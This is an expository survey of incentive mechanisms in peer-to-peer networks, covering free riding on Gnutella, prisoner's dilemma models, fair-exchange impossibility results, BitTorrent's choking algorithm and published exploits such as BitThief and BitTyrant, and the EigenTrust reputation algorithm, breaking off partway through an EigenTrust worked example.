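# Making Self-Interested Peers Cooperate: Reciprocity, Reputation and Punishment in Pairwise Exchange

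## Why strangers who trade messages may stop cooperating

A peer-to-peer system is a computer network whose participants supply one another with files, other data or storage directly, without a central operator. Each participant, or peer, is a program on a machine that somebody owns and pays for. Much of the work consists of pairwise exchanges, in which two peers each have something the other wants and each uses its own resources to send it. The file-sharing system BitTorrent is a familiar example. Two users downloading the same film hold different pieces of it, and each uses upload capacity to send the pieces the other lacks.

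Nothing forces a peer to do its half of an exchange. Its owner can save bandwidth and electricity by altering the software to keep receiving but stop sending. A peer that receives service and gives little or none is a free rider. Designers have tried to make free riding unprofitable through reciprocity (serving those who serve you), reputation (judging a stranger by what others report) and punishment (refusing service, expelling the cheat or confiscating a deposit). All three require someone to find out who failed to deliver. This is hard because the easiest way to cheat is to send nothing, and the receiver can't tell whether a peer sent nothing or the network lost its message.

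Early file-sharing networks had little protection of this kind, and a well-known study of Gnutella measured the result. On Gnutella, a user's query travelled from peer to peer, and the user then downloaded from a host that answered. In *Free riding on Gnutella*, Adar and Huberman (2000) ran a modified Gnutella program for 24 hours over a weekend in August 2000 and logged the traffic. Of the 33,335 hosts they counted, 22,084 (66 per cent) shared no files. The top 1 per cent of hosts offered 37 per cent of all the files. About 63 per cent of the hosts that did share files never answered a query in the log, most likely because nobody wanted what they had. The log did not show who was downloading, so the study could not measure how much the hosts that shared nothing took from others.

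Adar and Huberman warned that the network could collapse. Five years later, *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) updated their data and reported that the network's overall performance was getting worse. *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* disagrees with the forecast, using mathematical models to argue that such networks can operate effectively despite significant free riding. Both may be right about a network that depends on a few donors. It can keep running, but the donors then act much like central servers, and, as Adar and Huberman pointed out, a lawsuit need only target them.

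### One exchange as a game

A Gnutella download was one-sided: the host that supplied a file got nothing back for it, and nobody kept accounts. In a pairwise exchange both sides have something to lose. Vilaça and Rodrigues (2016), in *Accountability in Dynamic Networks*, describe such an exchange with a benefit β for receiving the partner's message and a cost of 1 for sending one's own. (They also allow for a cost of receiving; setting it to zero keeps the arithmetic short.) In each round both peers choose at the same moment whether to send. With β = 3, a peer's payoffs are these:

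| | Partner sends | Partner withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Peer sends** | β − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| **Peer withholds** | β = 3 | 0 |

In either column, the peer does better by exactly 1 if it withholds its message, so a peer that cares only about this round withholds it regardless of what it expects its partner to do. The partner reasons the same way, and both get 0 when they could each have had 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises for every β above 1. Mutual withholding is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no participant can gain by changing only its own.

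Repetition changes the peers' incentives. Suppose the two peers expect to meet again, and each will send until the other fails to send once, then never send again. How strongly this threat deters a peer from withholding messages depends on the discount factor δ, the number between 0 and 1 by which the peer multiplies the value of the next round's payoff. It can reflect the peer's impatience or the chance that its partner will still be there. A perfectly patient peer whose partner has a one-in-ten chance of leaving after each round has a δ of 0.9.

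Cooperating for good is worth

(β − 1) + δ(β − 1) + δ²(β − 1) + … = (β − 1)/(1 − δ).

Withholding now brings β once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when (β − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ β, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1/β.

For β = 3, the threshold for δ is one third. A peer with δ = 0.5 would get 4 from cooperating and 3 from cheating, so it keeps sending. At δ = 0.25, cooperating would yield only about 2.67, so the peer cheats. A trade that is barely worth making requires much more patience. For β = 1.1, δ must be at least 0.91.

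The punishment need not last forever. Under tit-for-tat, a peer sends in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Withholding from such a partner saves 1 now but loses one delivery, worth β, in the next round, so a peer gains nothing by withholding if δβ ≥ 1, the same condition as before.

This calculation is a small case of what game theorists call folk theorems, which show that players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation through the threat of punishment, even if they would not cooperate in a single round. Vilaça and Rodrigues list the conditions these theorems require. The benefits of the trade must exceed its costs. The participants must also be unable to foresee a last round. If both knew that round 100 was the last, neither would send in it, because no later round would remain in which to punish. Nothing done in round 99 could then affect round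 100, so neither would send in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Finally, each participant needs good enough information about past conduct to detect and punish a departure from cooperation promptly. Most proofs assume that this information is available, but in a peer-to-peer system it has to arrive in messages from other peers, who may have their own reasons for not sending them.

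A folk theorem also shows only that cooperation *can* be an equilibrium. Two peers that never send each other anything are in equilibrium too, at any discount factor.

### What one lost message does

The harsh rule and tit-for-tat both treat a missing message as a refusal. For example, if two peers, A and B, play tit-for-tat with β = 3 and the network loses A's message in round 2, B acts as if A had refused.

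| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sends | sends | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | sends, network loses it | sends | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | sends | withholds | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | withholds | sends | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | sends | withholds | −1 | 3 |

In round 3, B retaliates because it never received A's message. A sends as usual in that round because B delivered in round 2, but it receives nothing and retaliates in round 4. From then on, the two take turns retaliating. Each one's payoff alternates between −1 and 3, which averages 1 per round instead of the earlier 2, even though neither has ever cheated.

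A second error can end the trade. *Include noise*, a guide in the documentation for the Axelrod game-simulation software, shows a run in which one error makes two tit-for-tat players alternate between cooperating and defecting, and another leaves both defecting. In such simulations noise can flip a move either way, so a later error may restart cooperation. But network loss only turns messages into silence, so once two tit-for-tat peers have both gone silent, they stay silent. If 1 per cent of messages are lost at random, the first loss comes after about 50 rounds on average, because each round carries two messages. The peers then alternate, with only one sending per round, so the loss that ends the trade comes roughly 100 rounds later on average. Two honest peers will therefore typically have stopped trading after some 150 rounds.

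The known remedies make tit-for-tat retaliate less. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found that a generous version, which sometimes cooperates even after a defection, is highly effective against players that have not adapted to noise. A contrite version, which does not hit back when punished for its own mistakes, restores cooperation even faster against players that have adapted.

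Contrition is difficult here because A does not know that its message was lost. An acknowledgement from B would help, but if none arrives, A cannot tell whether the network dropped the message or the acknowledgement. In *Fair Exchange*, Torabi Dashti and Mauw retell the standard example of two generals who must attack together or lose, and who can communicate only by runners who may get lost. Every confirmation needs its own confirmation, so no protocol solves the problem, even though both generals are honest.

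B can be generous without such knowledge, but only up to a limit. Suppose B overlooks a missing message with probability *g*. Withholding still saves A 1, but A now loses a delivery only with probability 1 − *g*, so cheating stays unprofitable as long as δβ(1 − *g*) ≥ 1. With β = 3 and δ = 0.9, B can forgive up to about 63 per cent of omissions. A fixed allowance is riskier. If B excuses one missing message in fifty because the network loses about that many, a selfish A with a good connection can withhold one in fifty on purpose without B being able to tell.

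### Selfish peers, broken peers and evidence

So far both peers have tried to maximize their own benefit minus cost, but peers in real systems behave in more varied ways. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) sorts them into three kinds, whose initials give the BAR model its name. A Byzantine peer may do anything, because it is broken, somebody has taken it over, or it pursues some unknown aim, such as harming the others. An altruistic peer follows the protocol even when it would gain by deviating. A rational peer deviates only when this raises its own benefit minus cost.

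The distinction matters because an arrangement that keeps rational peers cooperating may not stop Byzantine ones from cheating. Torabi Dashti and Mauw give an example. Alice does not want to pay her taxi driver in advance, and Bob does not want to drive before she pays. She tears a 100-euro note in two and gives him half. Her half is worthless on its own, so she gains nothing by keeping it after the ride, and Bob must drive to get it. This works if both are rational, but a malicious Alice can still keep her half out of spite, and a malicious Bob can take his half and refuse to drive.

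Types of misconduct also differ in the evidence they leave. A commission is sending a message that the protocol forbids, such as two signed statements that contradict each other. An omission, or withholding, is not sending a message that the protocol requires. When messages are signed, a commission can produce a proof of misbehaviour, which is a set of signed messages that convinces any third party that the signer broke the protocol. In an example from Aiyer and colleagues, a peer signs a promise to store a file with a particular cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the contents), then answers a request for the file with a signed message that contains the wrong data. Anyone can compare the two messages. An omission produces only an accusation, one peer's report that another failed to send a required message. Aiyer and colleagues describe the resulting dispute as "he said/she said".

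Better logging cannot close this gap if outsiders cannot see the link between the two parties, as Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) proved in *Vigil*. Suppose peer *q* sends nothing to peer *s*, and *s* complains. In another possible history, *q* is honest, but *s* discards everything *q* sends and lies about it. *q* and *s* can each arrange their behaviour so that everyone else sees exactly the same messages in both histories. This holds even on a network that delivers everything on time.

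Accusations are more reliable when more peers make them. Cheng and colleagues study groups of nodes that must agree on a common record, with at most *f* of them Byzantine. It takes *f* + 1 accusers to guarantee that at least one is honest, because *f* or fewer could all be lying. A pairwise exchange has only one possible accuser, so a system that allows for even one liar cannot convict anyone on the victim's word alone. When the network drops messages, honest peers will also accuse each other. At a loss rate of 2 per cent, a rule that convicted on *f* + 1 accusations falsely accused 91.2 per cent of honest nodes. Requiring accusations from a majority of all nodes reduced that to 0.002 per cent, but a private trade can never have that many witnesses.

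Omissions can still be detected in some sense. *The Fault Detection Problem* divides all faults into four classes and proves that a detector can exist for exactly two of them, commission and omission. However, the detector may wrongly expose a correct node for a while, as long as it does not do so forever. Such evidence may be reason enough to stop trading with a peer, but it is a poor basis for confiscating their deposit.

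Much of this literature is about "accountability", a word with two meanings. In *Accountable Liveness*, Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues (2025), who also study protocols for agreeing on a common record, use it to mean that after a failure, the protocol should produce a "certificate of guilt" that names many culprits and no honest node. When such a protocol fails because nodes signed contradictory statements, certificates are available even if all but two of the nodes are adversaries. When it fails because messages did not come, certificates are possible only if adversaries control less than half of the nodes and the network breaks its time limits less than half of the time. For Vilaça and Rodrigues, a protocol enforces accountability when peers always cooperate until somebody deviates and no peer gains by deviating. This doesn't require a certificate. Two tit-for-tat players on a perfect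 network are accountable in this sense, even though they can't prove anything to a third party.

### Names that cost nothing

Punishing a peer requires recognizing it, but peers on an open network can easily change identities. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. If partners always trust a newcomer once, a peer that withholds its message and re-registers every round earns β minus the cost of an identity, while an honest peer earns β − 1. Whitewashing is therefore more profitable than honesty whenever a new identity costs less than sending a message.

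With enough strangers around, a free rider can cheat each of them once without even changing its name, unless they warn each other. A reputation system lets them do so, and judges each peer by what others report of its past conduct. But the reports often accuse a peer of failing to do something, which nobody else can check, and one party can make as many reports as it likes by using many false identities, which is called a Sybil attack. Such an attack also defeats any rule that counts accusers, because *f* + 1 names no longer guarantee that at least one belongs to an honest person. Aiyer and colleagues avoided the problem by designing for closed groups, such as the students of one dormitory, where a trusted authority decides who may join.

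### Why somebody can always keep the last message

Much of this monitoring and punishment would be unnecessary if every exchange were guaranteed to be fair, meaning that either both parties receive the other's item or neither does. Two parties cannot guarantee this on their own.

Messages travel one at a time, so one party must be the first to have enough to reconstruct the other's item. If Bob is first, Alice still needs something that only he can send, and if he stops there, he has her item without having given her his. Adding rounds or encrypting the items only changes which message is decisive. Even and Yacobi made this argument in 1980, and Rabin made it independently in 1981. Torabi Dashti and Mauw stress that it depends on a party maliciously withholding a message and applies even on a network with guaranteed delivery times.

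In 1999 Pagnia and Gärtner proved the same impossibility in another way, without assuming malice. On an asynchronous network, where a message may take any length of time, a waiting party can never distinguish a slow connection from a partner that has stopped, as Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner explain in *Fair Exchange*. The 1999 proof shows that a protocol for fair exchange would also solve consensus, the problem of getting separate machines to agree on one value, which is impossible on such a network if even one machine may crash. Orzan and Torabi Dashti (2008), in *Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus*, showed that neither problem is harder in general. Some failure detectors, components that report which machines seem to have crashed, make fair exchange solvable but not consensus, and others do the reverse.

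The solution is a third party that both sides trust. In the simplest version, it collects both items, checks them and passes them on. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even on a synchronous network, no solution exists without an identified process that every other process can trust in advance. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol for exchanging signatures, in which the third party acts only if one player cheats or crashes. More recent designs use a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, as the third party. *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025) uses the blockchain as the arbiter, and *DEXO* (2025), a scheme for selling data from internet-connected devices, relies on a smart contract, a program that runs on such a ledger. These exchanges still depend on trust, but in the ledger rather than in a person or company.

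For peers that swap thousands of small messages, taking every one to an arbiter would take more effort than the messages are worth. They can cut the goods into pieces instead. If two peers trade a thousand pieces one for one, the peer that moves last can keep one piece without sending one back. Until then, both keep sending because stopping would lose them all the remaining pieces. The problem of a known last round remains, since two peers that can both see which piece is last have a reason to withhold it and, expecting that, to withhold the one before it. A peer that might want something from the same partner later has a reason to send the last piece anyway.

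## BitTorrent: uploading to those who upload

Bram Cohen released BitTorrent in 2001 as a way to distribute a large file without overloading the server that first offers it. As Xu explains in *Performance Modeling of BitTorrent Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Networks* (2013), the publisher divides the file into pieces, typically 256 KB each, and lists a hash of each piece in a small "torrent file". A downloader can then check every piece it receives and discard any that don't match. A server called the tracker sends each newcomer the addresses of about 50 random peers from the swarm, the group of peers sharing the file. Some peers are seeds, which have the whole file and only upload. The others are still downloading and swap pieces with one another.

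### The choking algorithm

A peer keeps connections to dozens of neighbours but uploads to only about five of them at once. It "chokes" the rest, which means that it refuses for now to send them data but leaves the connection open. To "unchoke" a neighbour is to start serving it. The standard algorithm has four rules:

1. Every 10 seconds, the peer works out how fast each neighbour has sent it data over the last 20 seconds. Among the neighbours that want something it has, it unchokes the four fastest and chokes the others.
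2. It splits its upload capacity equally among the neighbours it is serving.
3. Every 30 seconds, it gives a fifth slot to a random neighbour, whatever that neighbour has sent. This "optimistic unchoke" gets newcomers started, since they have nothing to trade yet, and helps the peer find faster partners than its current ones.
4. If a partner stops sending, the peer stops serving that partner in return, except through the random slot.

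Suppose peer A can upload 100 KB per second, so each of its five slots is worth 20. Six neighbours want pieces from it.

| Neighbour | Sends to A (KB/s) | Receives from A (KB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| B | 32 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 20 |
| D | 12 | 20 |
| E | 10 | 20 |
| F | 6 | 0, or 20 in the random slot |
| G | 0 | 0, or 20 in the random slot |

G has just joined and has no pieces. If it wins the random slot, it soon has pieces to upload, and it may start sending to A at, say, 15 KB/s. G then ranks third at the next review and E drops out, although E is still sending as much as before.

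A does not need to know why a neighbour is slow or prove that it is cheating. A selfish owner, a crashed machine and a bad connection all lead to a low rate, and A responds to each by serving another peer. Mistakes also do little harm. In the tit-for-tat game, a single lost message set off endless retaliation, but here it lowers a measured rate slightly, and a peer that A has dropped can come back through the random slot.

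BitTorrent can still penalise a peer that is willing to upload but has no piece its partner lacks, because the partner treats this as a lack of cooperation. *Reinforcement Learning in BitTorrent Systems* (Izhak-Ratzin, Park and van der Schaar, 2010) attributes this problem to the algorithm's reliance on a short history. In the paper's version, each peer learns from its own longer history which partners tend to reciprocate. Peers running this version uploaded 64 per cent less to free riders than ordinary BitTorrent peers did, and fast peers finished downloading up to 33 per cent sooner. Other designs pool the histories of many peers, so each peer must decide whose reports to believe.

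### An auction rather than tit-for-tat

Cohen described this scheme as tit-for-tat, and most researchers followed him. *BitTorrent is an Auction* (Levin, LaCurts and colleagues, 2008) argued that the label is wrong and hides the scheme's weaknesses. In its model, each neighbour bids for A's bandwidth by uploading to A, and the four highest bidders win equal shares.

The table shows how A differs from a tit-for-tat player. F sends data to A, and a tit-for-tat player would send data back, but A gives F nothing unless it picks F by chance. B sends more than three times as much as E and receives no more. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate in every round, whereas the best reply to A is to upload just enough to rank fourth. B could cut its upload from 32 to 7 KB/s, just above F's rate, and still receive 20 KB/s.

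The model also differs from the prisoner's dilemma in the peers' goal. Levin and colleagues assume that a peer aims only to maximize its download speed and that its owner decides separately how much upload capacity to allow. The peer therefore has no reason to leave bandwidth unused, and would redirect the 25 KB/s it was wasting on A to other neighbours.

False identities make the problem worse. If B appears to A as two separate peers, each sending 11 KB/s, both rank above E and F, and B receives 40 KB/s in return for 22 KB/s. Levin and colleagues knew of no client that did this. Many clients make it harder by refusing more than one connection from the same internet address.

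### Three clients that exploit the rules

In *Faithfulness in Internet Algorithms* (2004), Shneidman, Parkes and Massoulie looked for weak points of this kind. Within three years, other researchers had built working clients that exploited them.

Locher, Moore and colleagues (2006) showed in *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap* that BitThief, a client that never uploads any real data, can download entire files at high speed, even from swarms without seeds. It gets its data mainly from optimistic unchokes, the upload slots that downloaders give to peers at random. A peer that connects to enough downloaders will have one of these slots most of the time. BitThief also reports to its neighbours that it has no pieces they want, so it looks like a newcomer.

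*Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit* (Sirivianos, Park and colleagues, 2007) presented an exploit that works similarly but also takes advantage of seeds. The modified client contacts the tracker every 15 seconds as if it had just joined, collects a new list of addresses each time, connects to every peer on the lists and uploads nothing. Connecting to more peers gives it more chances of getting a random slot. It also finds more seeds, which cannot select peers by how much they upload to them because seeds already have the whole file.

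Sirivianos and colleagues tested the exploit on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research machines, with about 300 peers downloading a 12 MB file. They limited every peer to 30 KB/s in each direction. Average download times, in seconds, were as follows:

| Share of free riders | Free riders | Cooperating peers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 741 |
| 10% | 823 | 872 |
| 40% | 1,299 | 1,290 |
| 60% | 1,720 | 1,581 |

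With 10 per cent free riders, a free rider finished sooner than a cooperating peer and used none of its upload capacity, but both took longer than any peer in a swarm without free riders. The speed advantage was gone at 40 per cent. At 60 per cent, cooperation was faster, because too few peers were left to give away random slots and those that did upload found one another. Even then, free riding took only about 9 per cent longer, which a user with a slow or metered uplink might accept. The set-up also helped free riders by having cooperating peers stay on as seeds after they finished.

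In public swarms, the free-riding client beat an ordinary one in 12 of 15 downloads, although Sirivianos and colleagues tried each swarm only once. The three failures were in swarms of roughly 50 to 75 peers with few seeds, where the tracker's usual list already covered most of the swarm. In another small swarm, which had about 31 seeds, the free-riding client found all the seeds and beat the ordinary client.

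Surprisingly, whitewashing did not help. In one variant, the client disconnected from each neighbour that had served and then choked it, and reconnected with a clean record. With 10 per cent free riders, its average download time rose from 823 to 852 seconds. Sirivianos and colleagues think the returning clients took random slots through which cooperative peers would have found each other, slowing the whole swarm.

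Free riders can do far more damage in larger numbers. In *Mitigating the Effect of Free-Riders in BitTorrent using Trusted Agents* (2008), Sherman, Stavrou and colleagues found that when 80 per cent of a swarm were free riders, a ten-minute download took a cooperating user about an hour. Adding trusted auditors to the swarm reduced the slowdown to 6 per cent, but it also reintroduced a party that everybody must trust. Sirivianos and colleagues proposed instead to limit which peers each peer may contact. Every peer would get the full membership list and use the same formula to work out who may connect to whom, so it could refuse any connection that was not permitted. They adapted the idea from BAR Gossip, a streaming protocol, and had not yet tested how much extra work it would give the tracker.

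BitTyrant does upload, but only where it expects data in return. To design it, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues (2007), in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, measured peers at 301,595 internet addresses over 48 hours in April 2006. They used the results to model how likely a neighbour is to reciprocate at each upload rate. According to the model, a peer sending 100 KB/s to each partner could cut this to 15 KB/s and reduce its chance of reciprocation by only 1 per cent, so the other 85 KB/s brought it almost nothing in return. A further cut to 10 KB/s would reduce the chance by about 40 per cent.

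BitTyrant searches for that threshold separately for each neighbour. It estimates the upload rate needed to win a slot and the download rate the slot would bring. It ranks neighbours by download gained per unit of upload, and serves them in that order until its capacity runs out. BitTyrant lowers its offer to a neighbour by 10 per cent if the neighbour has reciprocated for three 10-second rounds, and raises it by 20 per cent if the neighbour fails to reciprocate. In the example above, B's offer would fall from 32 KB/s to 6.6 KB/s after fifteen cuts, or seven and a half minutes. The next cut would put B below F, and B would lose the slot and then raise its offer to about 7 KB/s.

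Piatek and colleagues ran BitTyrant alongside Azureus, then the most popular client, in 114 real swarms, giving each client 128 KB/s of upload capacity. The median download was 1.72 times as fast with BitTyrant, and a quarter of downloads were at least twice as fast. The gain nearly vanished in 12 swarms, perhaps because many were new and a slow seed was holding everyone back. If the only seed provides 128 KB/s of new data, no newcomer can download faster than that, however well it trades. In *Clustering and Sharing Incentives in BitTorrent Systems* (2006), Legout, Liogkas and colleagues likewise found that with a weak seed, peers finish at about the same time whatever they contribute. These measurements date from 2006, when 128 KB/s was a fairly good uplink, so the gain may differ in size on today's connections.

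If everybody uses BitTyrant, download speeds depend on what peers do with the upload capacity they save. When all 350 peers in a PlanetLab swarm ran it and still gave away their spare capacity, downloads became faster on average because fast peers found useful partners sooner. But when the fast peers withheld capacity that no longer sped up their own downloads, the swarm lost uploads that had provided much of its speed. The average download time rose from 314 to 733 seconds for a slow peer and from 108 to 190 seconds for a peer with a 100 KB/s uplink.

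### Rewarding each bid in proportion

Levin and colleagues proposed a remedy that changes only how a peer divides its bandwidth. Under proportional share, a peer with upload capacity *U* looks at what each neighbour sent in the previous round and gives neighbour *j*

*U* × (amount *j* sent) / (total amount that all neighbours sent).

In the example, A receives 80 KB/s and has 100 KB/s to give, so it returns 1.25 KB/s for each 1 KB/s it receives. B gets 40 KB/s, C gets 25, D gets 15, E gets 12.5, F gets 7.5 and G gets nothing. If B cuts its upload to 7 KB/s, it gets only about 12.7. BitTyrant's trick no longer works because there is no threshold to find. Splitting into two identities doesn't help B either, because each would send 16 KB/s and receive 20, for the same total of 40.

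The paper's analysis supports a slightly weaker claim than its abstract, which calls this scheme strategy-proof. A peer could do better by giving nothing to neighbours that return little, but only if it knew every neighbour's capacity and all its rivals' bids, which a real peer does not. In simulations, this ideal strategy's division of bandwidth differed from the scheme's by about 30 per cent on average, but it improved download speed by well under 1 per cent.

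In 21 live swarms, a proportional-share client beat the standard client in all but one and did about as well as BitTyrant, although BitTyrant was often the fastest of the three. The proportional-share client did particularly well among BitTyrant peers, where a single peer using it finished in 70.5 seconds on average, compared with 86.9 seconds for a BitTyrant peer in the same position. Users can therefore benefit from adopting the client without waiting for others to switch.

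Collusion is harder to rule out. If all of A's neighbours agree to send it next to nothing, A will still divide its full capacity among them. One outsider that sends a normal amount breaks the arrangement, because it receives nearly all of A's capacity. Without an outsider, A can't tell whether its neighbours are holding back or are just slow. Levin and colleagues therefore had their client send each neighbour at most a fixed multiple of what that neighbour sends it, which limits the loss whether or not the neighbours are colluding.

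Proportional share still needs a way to serve newcomers, who have nothing to bid. The client used 80 per cent of its bandwidth for proportional rewards and the rest to try out new neighbours. Levin and colleagues also designed a way for newcomers to earn pieces by forwarding them. An established peer, A, sends the newcomer an encrypted piece, which the newcomer must forward to B, one of A's regular partners. B meanwhile sends A an encrypted piece of its own. Once B confirms that the right data arrived, A releases its key to both, and B releases its key to A. The newcomer can't use the piece without uploading it, because it can't read the piece until it has done so. But it has to trust A to send the key, so the established peer, rather than the newcomer, can now withhold the last message.

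### Hiding pieces from neighbours

A peer can also withhold information about what it has. BitTorrent peers tell each new neighbour which pieces they hold and announce each further piece as they complete it. A neighbour bids for a peer's bandwidth only if the peer has announced a piece the neighbour lacks. Levin and colleagues showed that a peer can nonetheless attract more bids by announcing only some of its pieces.

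Suppose P holds pieces 1 and 2. Its neighbours J and K hold the same pieces as each other, including some that P wants, but lack 1 and 2. If P announces both pieces, J may download piece 1 and K piece 2. J and K can then swap these pieces, so neither needs P any more and both have reason to upload to each other instead of to P.

If P announces only piece 1, both J and K must get it from P. Afterwards they still hold identical sets, so they have nothing to trade with each other. P then announces piece 2, as if it had just received it, and uploads it to both of them as well. P has made four deliveries instead of two, and J and K have had a reason to upload to it for twice as long.

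More generally, P withholds its announcements until a neighbour loses interest, then announces one piece that the neighbour lacks. It picks the piece that is most common among its other neighbours, because a rare piece would make them want to download from the recipient. By contrast, BitTorrent peers normally download the rarest piece first, which spreads scarce pieces through the swarm.

On PlanetLab, Levin and colleagues ran a peer that joined 20 seconds after everyone else, once hiding some of its pieces and once using the standard client. When it hid pieces, it kept its neighbours interested for much longer and finished sooner. A single pair of runs demonstrates the effect but gives little indication of its usual size. When every peer in the swarm hid pieces, downloads took 12 per cent longer on average. The slowdown was moderate because a peer that hides too much loses its bidders, so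 peers keep revealing pieces as interest fades.

A cruder form of withholding failed when Levin and colleagues had groups of peers in a 25-machine swarm hide one chosen block throughout the download. The other peers saw few copies of the block, so they treated it as rare and fetched it earlier than they otherwise would have. Hoarding sometimes slowed the hoarders' own downloads. But the hoarders never tried to demand more in return for the block, so the experiment did not measure what they could gain from a successful monopoly.

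Neighbours can detect a peer that claims pieces it lacks by requesting one and not receiving it. This test doesn't work on a peer that hides pieces it has, because the peer delivers everything it announces. Even the neighbours that supplied a hidden piece may not know that the peer has all of it, since several neighbours often supply parts of the same piece and a download can fail its hash check. Signed receipts could expose an incomplete list, but the peer could withhold those too.

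Proportional share does not remove this incentive, because it also takes bids only from interested neighbours. A peer that withholds bandwidth receives less in return, but it can still gain by hiding pieces it has. Levin and colleagues left open how peers should deal with one another when all of them hide pieces.

### Who keeps uploading after the download ends?

Choking gives a peer a reason to upload only while it is still downloading. Once it has the whole file, its neighbours have nothing to offer it, and it loses nothing by closing the program. This is the problem of the known last round. If the last seed leaves and none of the remaining peers has a particular piece, none of them can finish the download.

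Seeds therefore act out of generosity or because their owners haven't yet noticed that the download is done. They also need a different rule for choosing whom to serve. In early clients, seeds favoured the fastest downloaders, which let well-connected free riders take the most. Later versions choose peers at random or serve them in turn. In *Improving BitTorrent*, Chow, Golubchik and Misra propose a way to use seeds' capacity that hurts free riders without identifying them, and test it in simulations. Their method makes seeds harder to exploit but gives nobody a reason to become a seed.

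*Building Better Incentives for Robustness in BitTorrent* (Nielson, Spare and Wallach, 2011) tries to reward unreciprocated uploads by carrying credit from one swarm to the next. Each peer has a lasting identifier and records how much data others have sent it without getting anything back. When the peer later becomes a seed, it allots upload slots by lottery. Every peer gets one ticket, and those in its records get extra tickets in proportion to the logarithm of what they gave. Each peer records only its own experience, so it doesn't have to trust anyone else's reports.

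In simulations of 2,000 peers downloading a 1 GB file, peers with a record of seeding finished up to 50 per cent faster than those without. The advantage shrank when BitTyrant clients took part. Whitewashing brings no benefit because a new identity starts with no credit. A seed can limit Sybil attacks by reserving part of its bandwidth for known identities.

The scheme's weak point is that it depends on the same peers meeting again. For A to be rewarded by B, A must first seed to B, and B must later be seeding some other file that A wants. Nielson and colleagues invented a past for each peer and varied how many others knew of it, rather than simulating how such histories build up. The scheme seems most plausible for people who follow the same weekly television series, and much less plausible for someone who downloads one file a year.

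Private trackers, which admit only registered members, keep central accounts so that cooperation doesn't depend on the same peers meeting repeatedly. Members earn credit by seeding for anyone and can lose access if they only download. *Credit Mining*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, reports that these communities stay far smaller than public ones and that members must work to keep up their credit, sometimes by seeding files that already have plenty of seeds. Locher and colleagues add that such communities create many incentives to cheat. The Dandelion scheme pays uploaders in a currency that a central server manages, so it loses some of the scalability that made BitTorrent attractive.

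### Why swarms work anyway

Piatek and colleagues argued that BitTorrent worked despite these attacks "simply because most people use client software as-is". In the BAR model's terms, most users are altruistic peers, though more from inertia than kindness. Three programs accounted for 82 per cent of the peers in Piatek's 2006 survey, so a few developers determined how most of each swarm behaved.

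Some observers thought this would last. In *Google wants to be your Internet*, a 2007 discussion among network operators, one participant remarked that anyone could turn a standard client into a BitThief by changing a few settings, but that this "really hurts you in practice" and takes patience. The large view exploit's 12 wins in 15 seem to conflict with that remark, although the exploit relied on a client that keeps asking the tracker for new addresses, not just on a few changed settings. Piatek and colleagues also discuss an argument by Hales and Patarin that selfish clients need not ruin the system, because swarms with many generous peers survive while selfish swarms die out.

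Inertia is a fragile defence, because somebody else can do the tuning for users. Piatek and colleagues released BitTyrant as a finished program, and ETH Zurich's *BitThief* is available as source code from January 2007. A popular client could also adopt such a strategy in an ordinary update. Its developers would have some reason not to, since their own users would make up much of the swarm that slowed down. The developers of a small client don't have that reason, because nearly all the users slowed down would be using other clients.

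Developers can repair some weaknesses. When researchers found in 2014 that an attacker could tie up seeds' bandwidth and slow everyone else down, the makers of the client Vuze quickly issued a fix, according to TorrentFreak's *Attackers Can ‘Steal’ Bandwidth From BitTorrent Seeders, Research Finds*. BitTyrant and the hiding of pieces are harder to patch, because neither relies on a programming error. A BitTyrant peer sends only what it must to win a slot, so a neighbour may mistake it for a peer with a slow connection. A peer that hides pieces still delivers every piece it has announced, and may look like one that has only just started its download.

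## EigenTrust and later reputation systems: relying on what others report

A BitTorrent peer judges its neighbours by what they have recently sent it, so it cannot judge a stranger and gains nothing by helping a peer it will never meet again. Pouwelse and colleagues found in 2005 that more than 80 per cent of BitTorrent users went offline as soon as their downloads finished. A reputation system could help with both problems, because a peer that served one user well would get better service from others who heard about it.

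Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) proposed one of the best-known designs in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. They were mainly worried about malicious peers, who answered almost any query on networks like Gnutella with a fake or damaged file. They also suggested giving faster downloads to peers with high scores, which would discourage free riding.

### How EigenTrust turns ratings into scores

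After each download, peer *i* rates its supplier *j* as +1 or −1. An interrupted transfer can earn a −1 just as a fake file can, so *i* needn't know why the data stopped coming. The sum of these ratings is the local score *s*ᵢⱼ. Peer *i* then converts its local scores into shares:

*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(*s*ᵢₖ, 0).

Each peer's shares add up to 1, so a liar can't give an accomplice an arbitrarily high score. A peer that has no positive scores to report gives its whole weight to the pre-trusted peers, a small group such as the network's designers.

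EigenTrust counts a peer's opinion in proportion to how much others trust that peer. This sounds circular, but repeated calculation resolves it. Let *C* be the table of all the shares and *t* the list of every peer's current trust. Each step replaces *t* as follows:

*t* ← (1 − *a*)*C*ᵀ*t* + *ap*.

The first term divides each peer's trust among the peers it rates, in proportion to its shares. The second gives a fixed fraction *a* of all trust to the pre-trusted peers listed in *p*. The calculation stops when *t* no longer changes noticeably, which took fewer than 10 steps in a simulated network of 1,000 peers. Without the second term, the result would be the principal eigenvector of *C*ᵀ, which is where EigenTrust gets its name.

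Suppose A is the only pre-trusted peer and *a* is 0.2. A has local scores of 6 for B and 2 for C, so its shares are 0.75 and 0.25. B has a score of 5 for each of A and C, and C has a score only for A, which is 8. All the trust starts with A.

| Step | A | B | C |
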